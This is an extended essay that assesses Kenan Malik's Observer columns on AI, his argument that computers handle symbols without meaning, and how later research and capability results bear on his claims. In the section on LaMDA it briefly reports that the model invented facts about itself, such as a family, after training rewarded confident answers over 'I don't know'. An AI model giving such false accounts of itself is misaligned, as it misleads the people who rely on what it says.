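# Kenan Malik's Observer columns on machine intelligence and AI doom, assessed

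## The columns from 2018 to 2025 and how his position shifted

Kenan Malik (born 1960) is a British writer, lecturer and broadcaster who studied neurobiology and the history of science. He is best known for his books on race, multiculturalism and free speech, and for his column in the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. Between February 2018 and August 2025 he wrote at least ten columns there about artificial intelligence, arguing that computers handle symbols without understanding what they mean, that machines equal to humans are a long way off, and that talk of catastrophe hides the harm AI already does.

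Most of the later columns concern large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions and do tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can match or surpass humans at any intellectual task, which is roughly Malik's definition. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible disaster.

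### The columns in date order

*The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on fears about AI, appeared on 25 February 2018. Malik opened it with a robot cleaner that slips into Germany's finance ministry among the legitimate machines. In its headline, the Observer advised readers to worry less about the march of the robots and more about "techno panic".

Four months later, IBM's debating program, Project Debater, took on human opponents in San Francisco, including a former Israeli debating champion. In *Debating Humans and Machines* (2018), published on 24 June, Malik called the program a remarkable achievement and said it had held its own. But it worked by stringing together sentences from a library of articles and some prepared arguments, and at one point it added the stray word "voiceover" to the end of a sentence. Malik expected IBM to fix such errors,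 but he thought no improvement would give the program any grasp of what its words meant.

In 2019 Malik wrote about surveillance rather than machine intelligence. *Can We Escape Surveillance Culture?* came out on 19 May, and the Otago Daily Times reprinted it as *We are already living under mass surveillance*. It begins with a man in east London who covered his face to avoid a police facial recognition trial and was fined £90. In July Malik wrote a column on the data tools that local councils use to classify residents, and in the autumn he wrote short pieces on the global spread of AI surveillance and on techno-utopia and techno-dystopia.

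The pandemic prompted Malik to write *Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* (17 May 2020). By then, AI was helping to search for drugs and to diagnose and triage patients. Malik discussed how human and artificial intelligence differ. According to the headline, AI was unfit to make life-or-death decisions.

Malik returned to the subject on 19 June 2022, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and Google suspended him. One of LaMDA's replies to Lemoine was that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. In *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues*, Malik (2022) asked in what sense it had ever done so. He thought people should worry instead about biased software, privacy and state surveillance.

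Malik (2022) opened *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, published on 11 December 2022, with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, which had been released days earlier. He found the prose stolid but the attempt impressive. He noted that ChatGPT would also output the claim that nine women can produce one baby in a month. He expected such mistakes to become rarer, but he thought the real problem, one "that faces any form of artificial intelligence", was that computers have no access to meaning.

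*Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (11 June 2023) compared two events. Police in Georgia had arrested Randal Quran Reid, a young black man, for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The warrants were based on a false facial recognition match, and Reid spent six days in jail. Meanwhile, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined leading researchers in signing a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Malik thought Reid's case should have been at the centre of the debate, and he blamed the people who made and used the software more than the software itself.

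Malik (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* that alarm about AI grows out of an inflated idea of what it can do. The column appeared on 26 November, after OpenAI's board had sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. Malik also criticised alignment, the work of making AI systems act on intended goals and values. He wrote that people disagree about values, and that biased algorithms are biased because they already match the values of the society that produced their data.

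Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI prompted Malik to write *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (10 March 2024). He compared the technology companies with King Egbert, whose world government in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* takes charge of atomic weapons without asking the people it governs. Malik used the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for insisting that a technology is so dangerous that only a select few may control it.

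*DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2 February 2025) discusses DeepSeek R1, a Chinese chatbot whose low cost had made technology shares fall sharply. The column is more about money than machine intelligence. Malik wrote that DeepSeek was no cleverer than its American rivals but far cheaper, and that this exposed an industry whose business model "depends on hype".

*Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity* (Malik, 2025), the last of the ten columns, appeared on 3 August 2025. It begins with a 1940 survey of working-class children who read *Jane Eyre* and *Gulliver's Travels* outside school, and with a Nottinghamshire miner who read Chaucer and Darwin underground. The gist of the rest is available in a reworded repost, Learnopoly's *The prosperous AI where education has been devalued*. Malik argues that students use AI to avoid thinking because their culture has come to treat knowledge mainly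 as a means to something else, and that AI has benefited from that decline more than it has caused it.

The headlines don't reliably show how Malik's position shifted, because some columns had more than one. The DeepSeek column appeared under a headline about AI's "veil of mystique" and also as *The AI business model is built on hype*. The August 2025 column ran in print as *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*, which gives AI the prominence that Malik's own title gives knowledge.

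### What he repeated and what he reworded

Malik reuses his own sentences, which makes his small changes easy to see. A passage beginning "A computer manipulates symbols" appears in June 2018, June 2022 and December 2022, with the same reasoning each time. He argues that a program has rules for turning one string of symbols into another, but the rules do not specify what the symbols mean, so meaning is irrelevant to the computer. Humans manipulate symbols too, he says, but for them the semantics (what the symbols mean) matters as well as the syntax (their form).

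In a paragraph found only in the 2018 version, Malik considered programs that link "cat" to "animal", "four legs" and "miaow", and denied that a machine can learn what words mean by relating them to one another. By June 2022 he had replaced that paragraph, now allowing that a language model can become adept at recognising what humans find meaningful, though nothing is meaningful to the model itself. In December 2022 he widened his description of a program to say that it might also "recognise statistical patterns", which suits ChatGPT better than talk of rules alone. He also described humans, for the first time in this passage, as "embodied and embedded in the world".

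Between 2018 and June 2022, Malik changed his wording about meaning in a way that affects his argument. In 2018 he wrote that meaning emerges through a process "not of computation" but of social interaction, and in June 2022 that the process is "not merely of computation" but of social interaction too. The earlier wording implies that computation is the wrong kind of process to produce meaning, whereas the later wording makes it one ingredient and implies that a machine lacks the other, a social life, which it might in principle acquire. It is unclear whether Malik intended so large a concession, because even in 2018 he described meaning as something that a social world makes out of "mechanical brain processes", so some kind of processing was always part of his account. He did not remark on the change, and in December 2022 he left the sentence out.

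From 2023 Malik relied more on a second claim, writing in June 2023, November 2023 and March 2024 that ChatGPT, or current models in general, had "negligible understanding of the real world". His earlier claim about symbols, that meaning is irrelevant to a computer, implies that computers understand nothing and that better engineering will not change this. Negligible understanding, however, could grow. He had not dropped the older argument, since in November 2023 he wrote in a single sentence that ChatGPT cannot grasp the meanings of words "as humans do" and that it understands little of the world. But he had begun to lean on a claim that tests can at least partly check, and to draw a bigger conclusion from it. In 2018 he used the point about meaning to distinguish people from machines, whereas in March 2024 he made the point about negligible understanding alongside an assurance that these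 models were "not about to extinguish humanity".

Malik's definition of AGI also changed. In June 2023 he meant machines that can understand or learn any intellectual task a person can, and he treated a superior form of intelligence as a further step. In November 2023 he meant a machine that could "accomplish, or surpass" any such task. By February 2025 he was defining AGI as superintelligent machines that surpass humans on any cognitive task. This is much harder to meet than the June 2023 definition, so his 2023 claim that AGI was far off was bolder than the same claim would be under the 2025 definition.

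### Whether he changed his mind

The columns' central idea, that meaning lies in social life rather than inside the individual head, is much older than the columns. The blogger Murphy (2016), in *Kenan Malik's Extended Mind*, summarised a chapter of Malik's book *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000) as arguing that language structures the human mind, that language is public, and that the mind is therefore public. Malik's attitude to fear of technology is nearly as old. In a 2002 essay, reissued as *Why human agency matters* (2021), he treated dread of biotechnology as a symptom of lost confidence in people's power to direct their own affairs. He ended his June 2023 column with the same diagnosis of fears about AI, arguing that what should worry us is our fatalism.

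Most of the apparent shift in Malik's position is a change of subject. He applied the word "fantasy" to sentient machines in June 2022, to extinction by AI in 2023, and to the promises of executives such as Musk and Altman in February 2025, each time challenging an inflated claim then in the news. His concern with surveillance hardly changed. He published a column called *Stumbling into the Panopticon* in 2019, wrote in June 2022 that we were "stumbling towards" a digital panopticon, and wrote a year later that we had stumbled into one. In June 2023 he also reused a remark about ambient surveillance by the entrepreneur Maciej Ceglowski that he had first quoted in May 2019.

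In the DeepSeek column, Malik allows machines a wider range of successes than he had before. He grants that AI can surpass humans "in specific fields", including solving mathematical problems and identifying disease patterns. In 2018 he had already accepted that machines beat people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he explained those victories by the games' defined rules and fixed end points, and that explanation does not fit spotting disease. He does not say how the newer successes affect his earlier account of machines' limits. The column also leaves out his argument from meaning, but this is weak evidence of a shift, because his topic is the economics of the industry and he still insists on the "profound unreliability" of every LLM.

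The August 2025 column also develops its thesis from an earlier aside. In December 2022, Malik quoted the educator John Warner's view that schools reward students for regurgitating information, so ChatGPT's success with essays mainly reflects what we value.

This leaves two plausible changes of view, neither of which Malik announced. He softened "not" to "not merely", and he moved from flatly denying that meaning matters to a computer towards estimating how much current systems understand. Both changes make his position easier to defend and easier to test against evidence. His website showed no further column on AI by mid-October 2025, and he does not appear to have retracted or restated any of these claims since.

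### Four kinds of statement

The columns mix statements that call for different kinds of assessment.

- Claims about concepts. An example is the claim of June 2018 that relating one word to another does not tell you what either means. No test score settles this alone, because people who agree on the score may still disagree about what meaning is.
- Descriptions of systems at the time. In June 2022 Malik reported that language models did much worse than people on questions needing a little social sense, such as why Jordan leaned towards Tracy before telling her a secret. Such a report can be accurate when written and out of date soon after.
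- Forecasts. In December 2022 Malik wrote that GPT-4, due the next year, would be more persuasive than ChatGPT and make fewer errors. Few of his other forecasts carry a date. "A long way" from AGI names no year. The nearest he came was in November 2023, when he quoted the IBM scientist Grady Booch's suggestion that AGI will not arrive even in the lifetime of our children's children, and that is Booch's forecast, which Malik cited in support of his own vaguer one.
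- Judgments of value or policy. In June 2022 he called for more transparency from technology companies and state institutions about their use of AI for surveillance and control. Someone who thinks him wrong about machine understanding can agree with this entirely.

A single sentence often belongs under more than one of these headings. When Malik wrote in March 2024 that the problems AI poses are "not existential, but social", he was describing harms already under way, predicting that a much larger one would not come, and judging where public concern ought to go. A reader could accept the description but reject the prediction, and would then have to decide separately whether to agree with the judgment.

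## The argument that computers handle symbols but not meaning

The passage about symbols that Malik carried from column to column contains a short argument. With one unstated step added, it goes like this:

1. A computer transforms strings of symbols by following rules, or finds statistical patterns in them.
2. Neither the rules nor the patterns specify what the symbols mean.
3. Meaning comes from living as an embodied, social being.
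4. A computer is not such a being. (Malik takes this for granted.)
5. So a computer grasps no meaning, however fluent its output.

Malik's conclusion needs a stronger third premise than the one he gives. He wrote in June 2022 that "meaning for humans" comes through our existence as social beings, and he used the phrase again that December. This could be true even if something nonhuman acquired meaning in another way. To rule that out, he needs to claim that social existence is the only way to acquire meaning, and he offers no separate argument for this.

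Malik's own example is LaMDA's remark about friends and family, its answer when Lemoine asked what gave it pleasure or joy. On his account, LaMDA learned in training to connect questions about joy with answers about company, but it did not learn what a family is, and it has no social life in which to find out. The remark is therefore meaningful to us but not to LaMDA.

LaMDA never had the family Malik asks about, so its reply was false. But a sentence must mean something to be false, so Malik's question shows that LaMDA invents facts about itself, which is a different failing from not understanding words. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) traced such inventions to LaMDA's training. Its trainers asked it to name its favourite island, approved of "Hawaii" and marked down "I don't know" for being unspecific. He agreed that the model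 was "bullshitting" and had no body or past to report on, but held that it understood a good deal. The invented family therefore can't settle his disagreement with Malik, which depends on Malik's further claim that the sentence was never meaningful to LaMDA "itself".

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known version of this argument, the Chinese room, in 1980. In the New Statesman's 2024 retelling, you sit in a locked room while someone passes notes in Chinese under the door. You can't read them, but a manual tells you which symbols to send back, and the people outside come to believe you understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that computers only apply syntactic rules, and that minds must result from biological processes that computers can at best simulate.

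In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could connect to the things they stand for if they are defined only by other symbols. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find each unfamiliar word defined by other unfamiliar words. This is the symbol grounding problem, where "grounding" means the connection between a symbol and its object. *Language writ large* applies the problem to ChatGPT, which lacks the senses and movements through which people connect words to things.

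Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the idea to language models in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks for help, the octopus does not know what a bear is. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

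Malik's book *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000) agrees with Searle that computers handle symbols without understanding what they mean, but disagrees with him about where people's understanding comes from. According to the review in Times Higher Education, *Agonising nature of humans* (2001), Malik rejected both Searle and Daniel Dennett because each placed the mind inside the head, Searle as hardware and Dennett as software. Malik saw the mind as an interaction that has biological, social and historical sides.

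The book's main target was also wider than computers. In *Materialism mechanism and the human mind*, a New Humanist essay on the book's themes, Malik described nonhuman animals as resembling machines in lacking "agency and will". Long before he wrote about chatbots, he argued that only humans are both objects that science can study and subjects who can shape their own fate.

### What rules and patterns can carry

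Malik's description of a computer is accurate at the lowest level, but it leaves out how an LLM comes to behave as it does. Programmers write the training procedure and the arithmetic, but not rules for answering questions. As Anthropic (2025) put it, language models "learn their own strategies to solve problems", which even their developers mostly don't understand. Malik could accept all this, and he partly acknowledged it in December 2022 when he mentioned statistical patterns. But he also writes of the "mechanical brain processes" that underlie human thought, so a low-level description settles little about whether a system understands.

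The argument depends more on whether patterns among words can carry meaning. Malik used the example of "cat" in 2018 to deny that they can, but some theories of meaning imply that he was wrong. In distributional semantics, a word's relations to other words determine its meaning. In conceptual role semantics, a concept's role in inference determines its meaning. For example, calling something a dog lets you infer that it is an animal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Piantadosi and Hill applied the second theory to LLMs.

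Neither theory gives a complete account of reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets connect "water" with the same words and draw the same inferences from it, yet they are talking about different liquids. Malik is therefore right that relations among words don't fix everything a word means, but those relations may still carry information about the world.

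A language model can learn to make legal moves in a board game from sequences of moves alone. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The games consisted of random legal moves. The model received each move as one of 60 labels, with no rules and no picture of the board. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

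They then trained probes, small programs that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, whereas a similar probe on an untrained model was wrong about 26%. To test whether the model used this internal representation of the board, the researchers altered its activity until the probe read one square differently. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

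*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later corrected one detail. The model records each disc as "mine" or "yours", not as black or white, and a simpler probe can read the board when the discs are labelled this way. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) added support for the view that such models learn the structure of the game.

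The editing step matters because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns, a researcher may be able to read information from a model that the model never uses. Here the model did use the information, so training on symbols alone had produced more than a list of which symbols follow which. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves determine where every disc lies, and no collection of text determines the state of the world so completely.

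Work on a commercial language model comes closer to Malik's subject. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from features that roughly match human concepts, and used it to trace a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

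The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route only partly explains its answer. The researchers reported the cases where their method succeeded, and it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, one good case is enough to show that an LLM can use an internal stand-in for Texas when the prompt never names the state. This is hard to reconcile with Malik's statement that "to a computer, meaning is irrelevant", if meaning includes knowing which city belongs to which state. He can still ask what connects that stand-in to the actual Texas.

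### Whether meaning needs a body and a social life

Mandelkern and Linzen offer the strongest answer to that question. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in sand, and a student called Luke who texts the same words to a friend. Luke knows of Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence he has read, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has still said something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. He needs neither acquaintance with Peano nor substantial true beliefs about him.

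An LLM learns from text with the same history, so its isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring to things. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, and they leave that question open.

This reply is awkward for Malik, because he had used the same reasoning in his book. Murphy quotes him saying that many Westerners have separate ideas of "ash" and "elm" but cannot tell the trees apart. Malik followed Putnam in holding that reference is "socially fixed", and wrote that the knowledge of gardeners and botanists helps him refer to a rose. If so, he can't dismiss a model's use of "rose" just because the model has never seen or smelled one. He has to argue that the model doesn't belong to the community that fixes the word's reference, since on his theory social membership matters more to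 reference than having a body.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that LLMs don't borrow a word's reference from other speakers, because doing so requires intending to use the word as they do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Intentions also determine whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The paper argues that LLMs have no such intentions because they are trained only to predict tokens, the fragments into which software divides text.

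Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence is weaker than it looks. A model's initial encoding of "bat" is the same whichever meaning is intended, as they point out, but later layers move information between words, so the rest of the sentence can change how the model processes "bat". Their standard for an unspoken intention is also modest, since it requires that a thought with the right content explain what the speaker says. The Texas features explain the answer "Austin" in something like this way. They could reply that nothing makes those features about Texas, since a set of numbers can be interpreted in endless ways. This is the grounding problem again, and inspecting the model's internal states won't resolve it without a theory of what makes any such state about anything.

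The best way to defend Malik's social account is to drop his sharp division between symbols and meaning. *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, starts from Wittgenstein's suggestion that we can often explain a word's meaning by describing its use. People use words while they work, argue and look after one another, and written text preserves part of that use. An LLM can model that part, which is why its output makes sense to us, though readers supply much of the rest.

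Their example resembles LaMDA's remarks about its family. They gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences of the pandemic, and it produced an account of anxiety and intrusive thoughts that they call easy to identify with, though no one had had those experiences. Durt and colleagues attribute the answer to patterns in how people write about distress, not to any distress in the model. This explanation fits fluent models better than Malik's does, because he has to explain why a machine to which meaning is irrelevant so often produces a meaningful reply. But Durt and colleagues also accept that statistical patterns carry some meaning, which Malik denied in 2018.

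### Two kinds of understanding

Much of the dispute comes from using "understanding" in two senses. Functional understanding is judged by what a system can do with information, such as explain it, draw inferences from it and apply it. Lived understanding requires a body, a social life and caring about what one thinks about. Malik's claim that LaMDA's sentence was never meaningful to LaMDA concerns the lived kind, but he appealed to the functional kind when he cited models' failure to explain why Jordan leaned towards Tracy.

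If Malik means lived understanding, his conclusion follows easily, and no test score could refute it. A model could answer every question about families correctly without having a family or caring about one. Agüera y Arcas objects that such a claim is unfalsifiable, and he argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Malik could still be right, because people can give reasons for and against a conceptual claim that no experiment can settle. But the objection does mean that he can't conclude from the lack of lived understanding alone that a model will fail at any particular task.

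In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This finding is relevant to whether a model can handle the concept of joy, but it doesn't show whether a model that produces a sentence about joy has ever enjoyed anything.

If Malik means functional understanding, evidence can count against him, and some already did at the time. Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA correctly answered that she would try the drawer. One chosen conversation is much weaker evidence than the systematic tests Malik cited, but both bear on the same claim, and better models could overturn the results he relied on.

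Tests can also detect some effects of having no body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes earlier work in which LLMs had difficulty judging how strongly single words are tied to the senses and to movement. In another study, extra training on some human ratings substantially improved their judgments. These results suggest that a lack of sensory experience can leave gaps in a model's knowledge of words, and that text and numbers can fill at least some of those gaps.

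Malik's argument is weakest where he moves from one kind of understanding to the other, as when he contrasted ChatGPT's fixable mistakes with the "fundamental problem" of meaning. If that problem concerns lived understanding, it could remain even after every mistake was fixed, and we could not then use it to judge how capable AI can become.

### Reckoning and judgment

In his column of 17 May 2020, Malik used the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's related distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is calculation and pattern recognition, at which computers excel. Judgment is thought grounded in ethical commitment, and Malik followed Smith in holding that machines lack it. He was writing about medicine, where the difference has practical consequences because a program may identify a disease without caring whether the patient lives.

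In a trial published four years later, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy separately from responsibility. They gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources.

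The model was the better reckoner on those cases. That is a reason to consult it, and perhaps for doctors to defer to it more often than they did. But the trial did not test who should decide whether a frail patient undergoes a risky operation, or who should answer to the family if the advice is wrong. A higher score can't settle those questions, because an accountable person has to be able to explain a decision, accept blame for it and change how they work.

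Accountability does not depend on lived understanding either. A hospital has no body or feelings, yet a patient can sue it and a regulator can make it change its procedures. Someone who thinks GPT-4 understands medicine can therefore still insist that a doctor or hospital be held accountable for what the model recommends.

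## His claims about what AI could do, checked against later results

Many of Malik's statements about AI concern functional understanding or make a forecast, so later models can show whether he was right.

### ChatGPT's mistakes

In December 2022, Malik listed three ChatGPT errors, including its answer about nine women and one baby. The other two were its claims that a kilo of beef is heavier than a kilo of compressed air and that crushed glass is good for your health.

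ChatGPT's answer about the nine women misapplies a rule for dividing work. If one labourer digs a ditch in nine days, nine labourers can dig it in one. The same calculation has nine women producing a baby in one month, but a pregnancy can't be divided among them. Nine women can have nine babies in nine months, an average of one a month, but the first still takes nine months. The software engineer Fred Brooks made this a standard joke about late projects in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), so the error very probably came from faulty reasoning and not from a gap in ChatGPT's training text.

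Malik was right that GPT-4 would make fewer errors. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and reported that it scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on internal tests of factual accuracy.

His phrase "incremental improvement" has held up less well. If he meant only that better answers would not solve the problem of meaning, no gain in accuracy could refute him. But as an estimate of how much the answers would improve, it was far too low. Within four years, models went from failing riddles about babies to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

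### Jordan, Tracy and the social test

The question Malik used in June 2022, about why Jordan leaned towards Tracy, comes from SocialIQa, a test of common sense about social situations. For *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) collected 38,000 multiple-choice questions from online workers, each with three possible answers. The right answer to the Jordan question is that Jordan wanted to make sure nobody else could hear. The style of a wrong answer can reveal that it is wrong, so many of the wrong answers they used were correct answers to a different but related question. The best models of 2019 scored more than 20 percentage points below people.

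Malik wrote that machines "fared much worse than humans", which was true of general-purpose models. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) reported that GPT-3, without special training, scored 55%, when guessing would score 33%. But a year before Malik's column, Lourie and colleagues at the same institute had reported in *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) that a model trained on questions of this kind scored 83.2%, close to the human level.

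Newer tests are harder. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) asks questions about short videos. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 85% at recognising what people intend, but only 50% when asked how events would have gone if something had been different, and 29% on moral dilemmas. People scored about 85% to 93% on every kind of question. In *LUDIUS* (2026), models direct a robot through everyday encounters with people. The leading companies' best models passed about 88% of the episodes that tested their strongest skills, which included handling ambiguous instructions.

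Malik's broader claim in June 2022, that social context "trips up the most adept machines", has held up better than his example. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one writer's judgment of one model, though he reports that most users' feedback was also negative.

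### "Cutting and pasting text"

In June 2023 Malik wrote that ChatGPT was "supremely good at cutting and pasting text" and little more than a "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

The first phrase is wrong if taken literally, because a language model stores numbers rather than a library of passages, although it can memorise and repeat some text. The phrase suits IBM's Project Debater much better, since that program did work by cutting and pasting. As a metaphor, it implies that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, and the best test of that claim is a problem nobody has solved.

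In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator maps some smaller part of the space into itself, because there is always a direction that it only stretches or rotates. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether something similar holds for every operator on a separable Hilbert space, the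 standard infinite-dimensional case, if the operator can't stretch vectors without limit. The paper constructs such an operator that has no such part. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

The models could not have pasted these results together from existing text, because the answers weren't in it, though they did build on earlier mathematics, as human mathematicians do. Games provide a different kind of evidence. According to 新智元's Chinese technology report *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. On the 25 public games, it needed 64% fewer actions than the human baseline.

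Malik's other phrase from these years, "negligible understanding of the real world", is harder to judge by mathematics, because he could call mathematics a world of symbols, so medicine is a fairer test. GPT-4 had been available for a year when he repeated the phrase in March 2024, and it outscored doctors on written cases in the diagnostic trial published later that year. Whether or not it had the understanding that comes from lived experience, its functional understanding was already more than negligible.

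### How far off AGI is

In June 2023 Malik wrote that AGI was "a long way" off, and in March 2024 he wrote the same about superintelligent machines. The speed of progress since then is relevant to both claims.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by time horizons. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's was a few minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours by November 2026, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR revised its method, it noted that the doubling time in its original data, for 2019 to 2025, had been about seven months (METR, 2026).

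Even people who follow AI progress closely expected less. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. She revisited that forecast less than two months later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

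These numbers are easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. As of January 2026, METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

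Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These weaknesses seriously undermine any claim that AGI has arrived under Malik's 2023 definition, which covers every intellectual task a person can do. Models may be catching up, since METR rated the best recent evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

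Malik was therefore right in 2023 that AGI had not arrived and was not about to. His claim that it was "a long way" off is vague, but it now looks doubtful. Grady Booch's remark about our children's children is much bolder, because it rules out AGI for most of a century. Three years of progress have given it little support. It could still come true if judgment proves far harder to automate than mathematics and programming, but Malik gave no evidence for a delay that long.

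### What the NewsGuard figures measure

In February 2025 Malik called all LLMs profoundly unreliable, based on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time. The figures for ten leading chatbots were 40% and 22%.

Those percentages don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that NewsGuard's prompts come from a catalogue of provably false claims. NewsGuard typically puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request for text that spreads it. An audit covers ten claims, or 30 prompts per chatbot, so a rate of 30% means nine bad responses. The claims change between audits, and the results vary with them.

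The false information rate for leading chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero, as The Decoder reported. If the remaining responses were all debunkings, their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. Chatbots had begun searching the web and answering nearly everything, so they gave more good answers as well as more bad ones. The false information rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

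Chatbots' unreliability has to be judged against what people would otherwise use, such as search engines. NPR and NewsGuard compared the two in 2026 by putting 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 responses and search engines in 18 of 120, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

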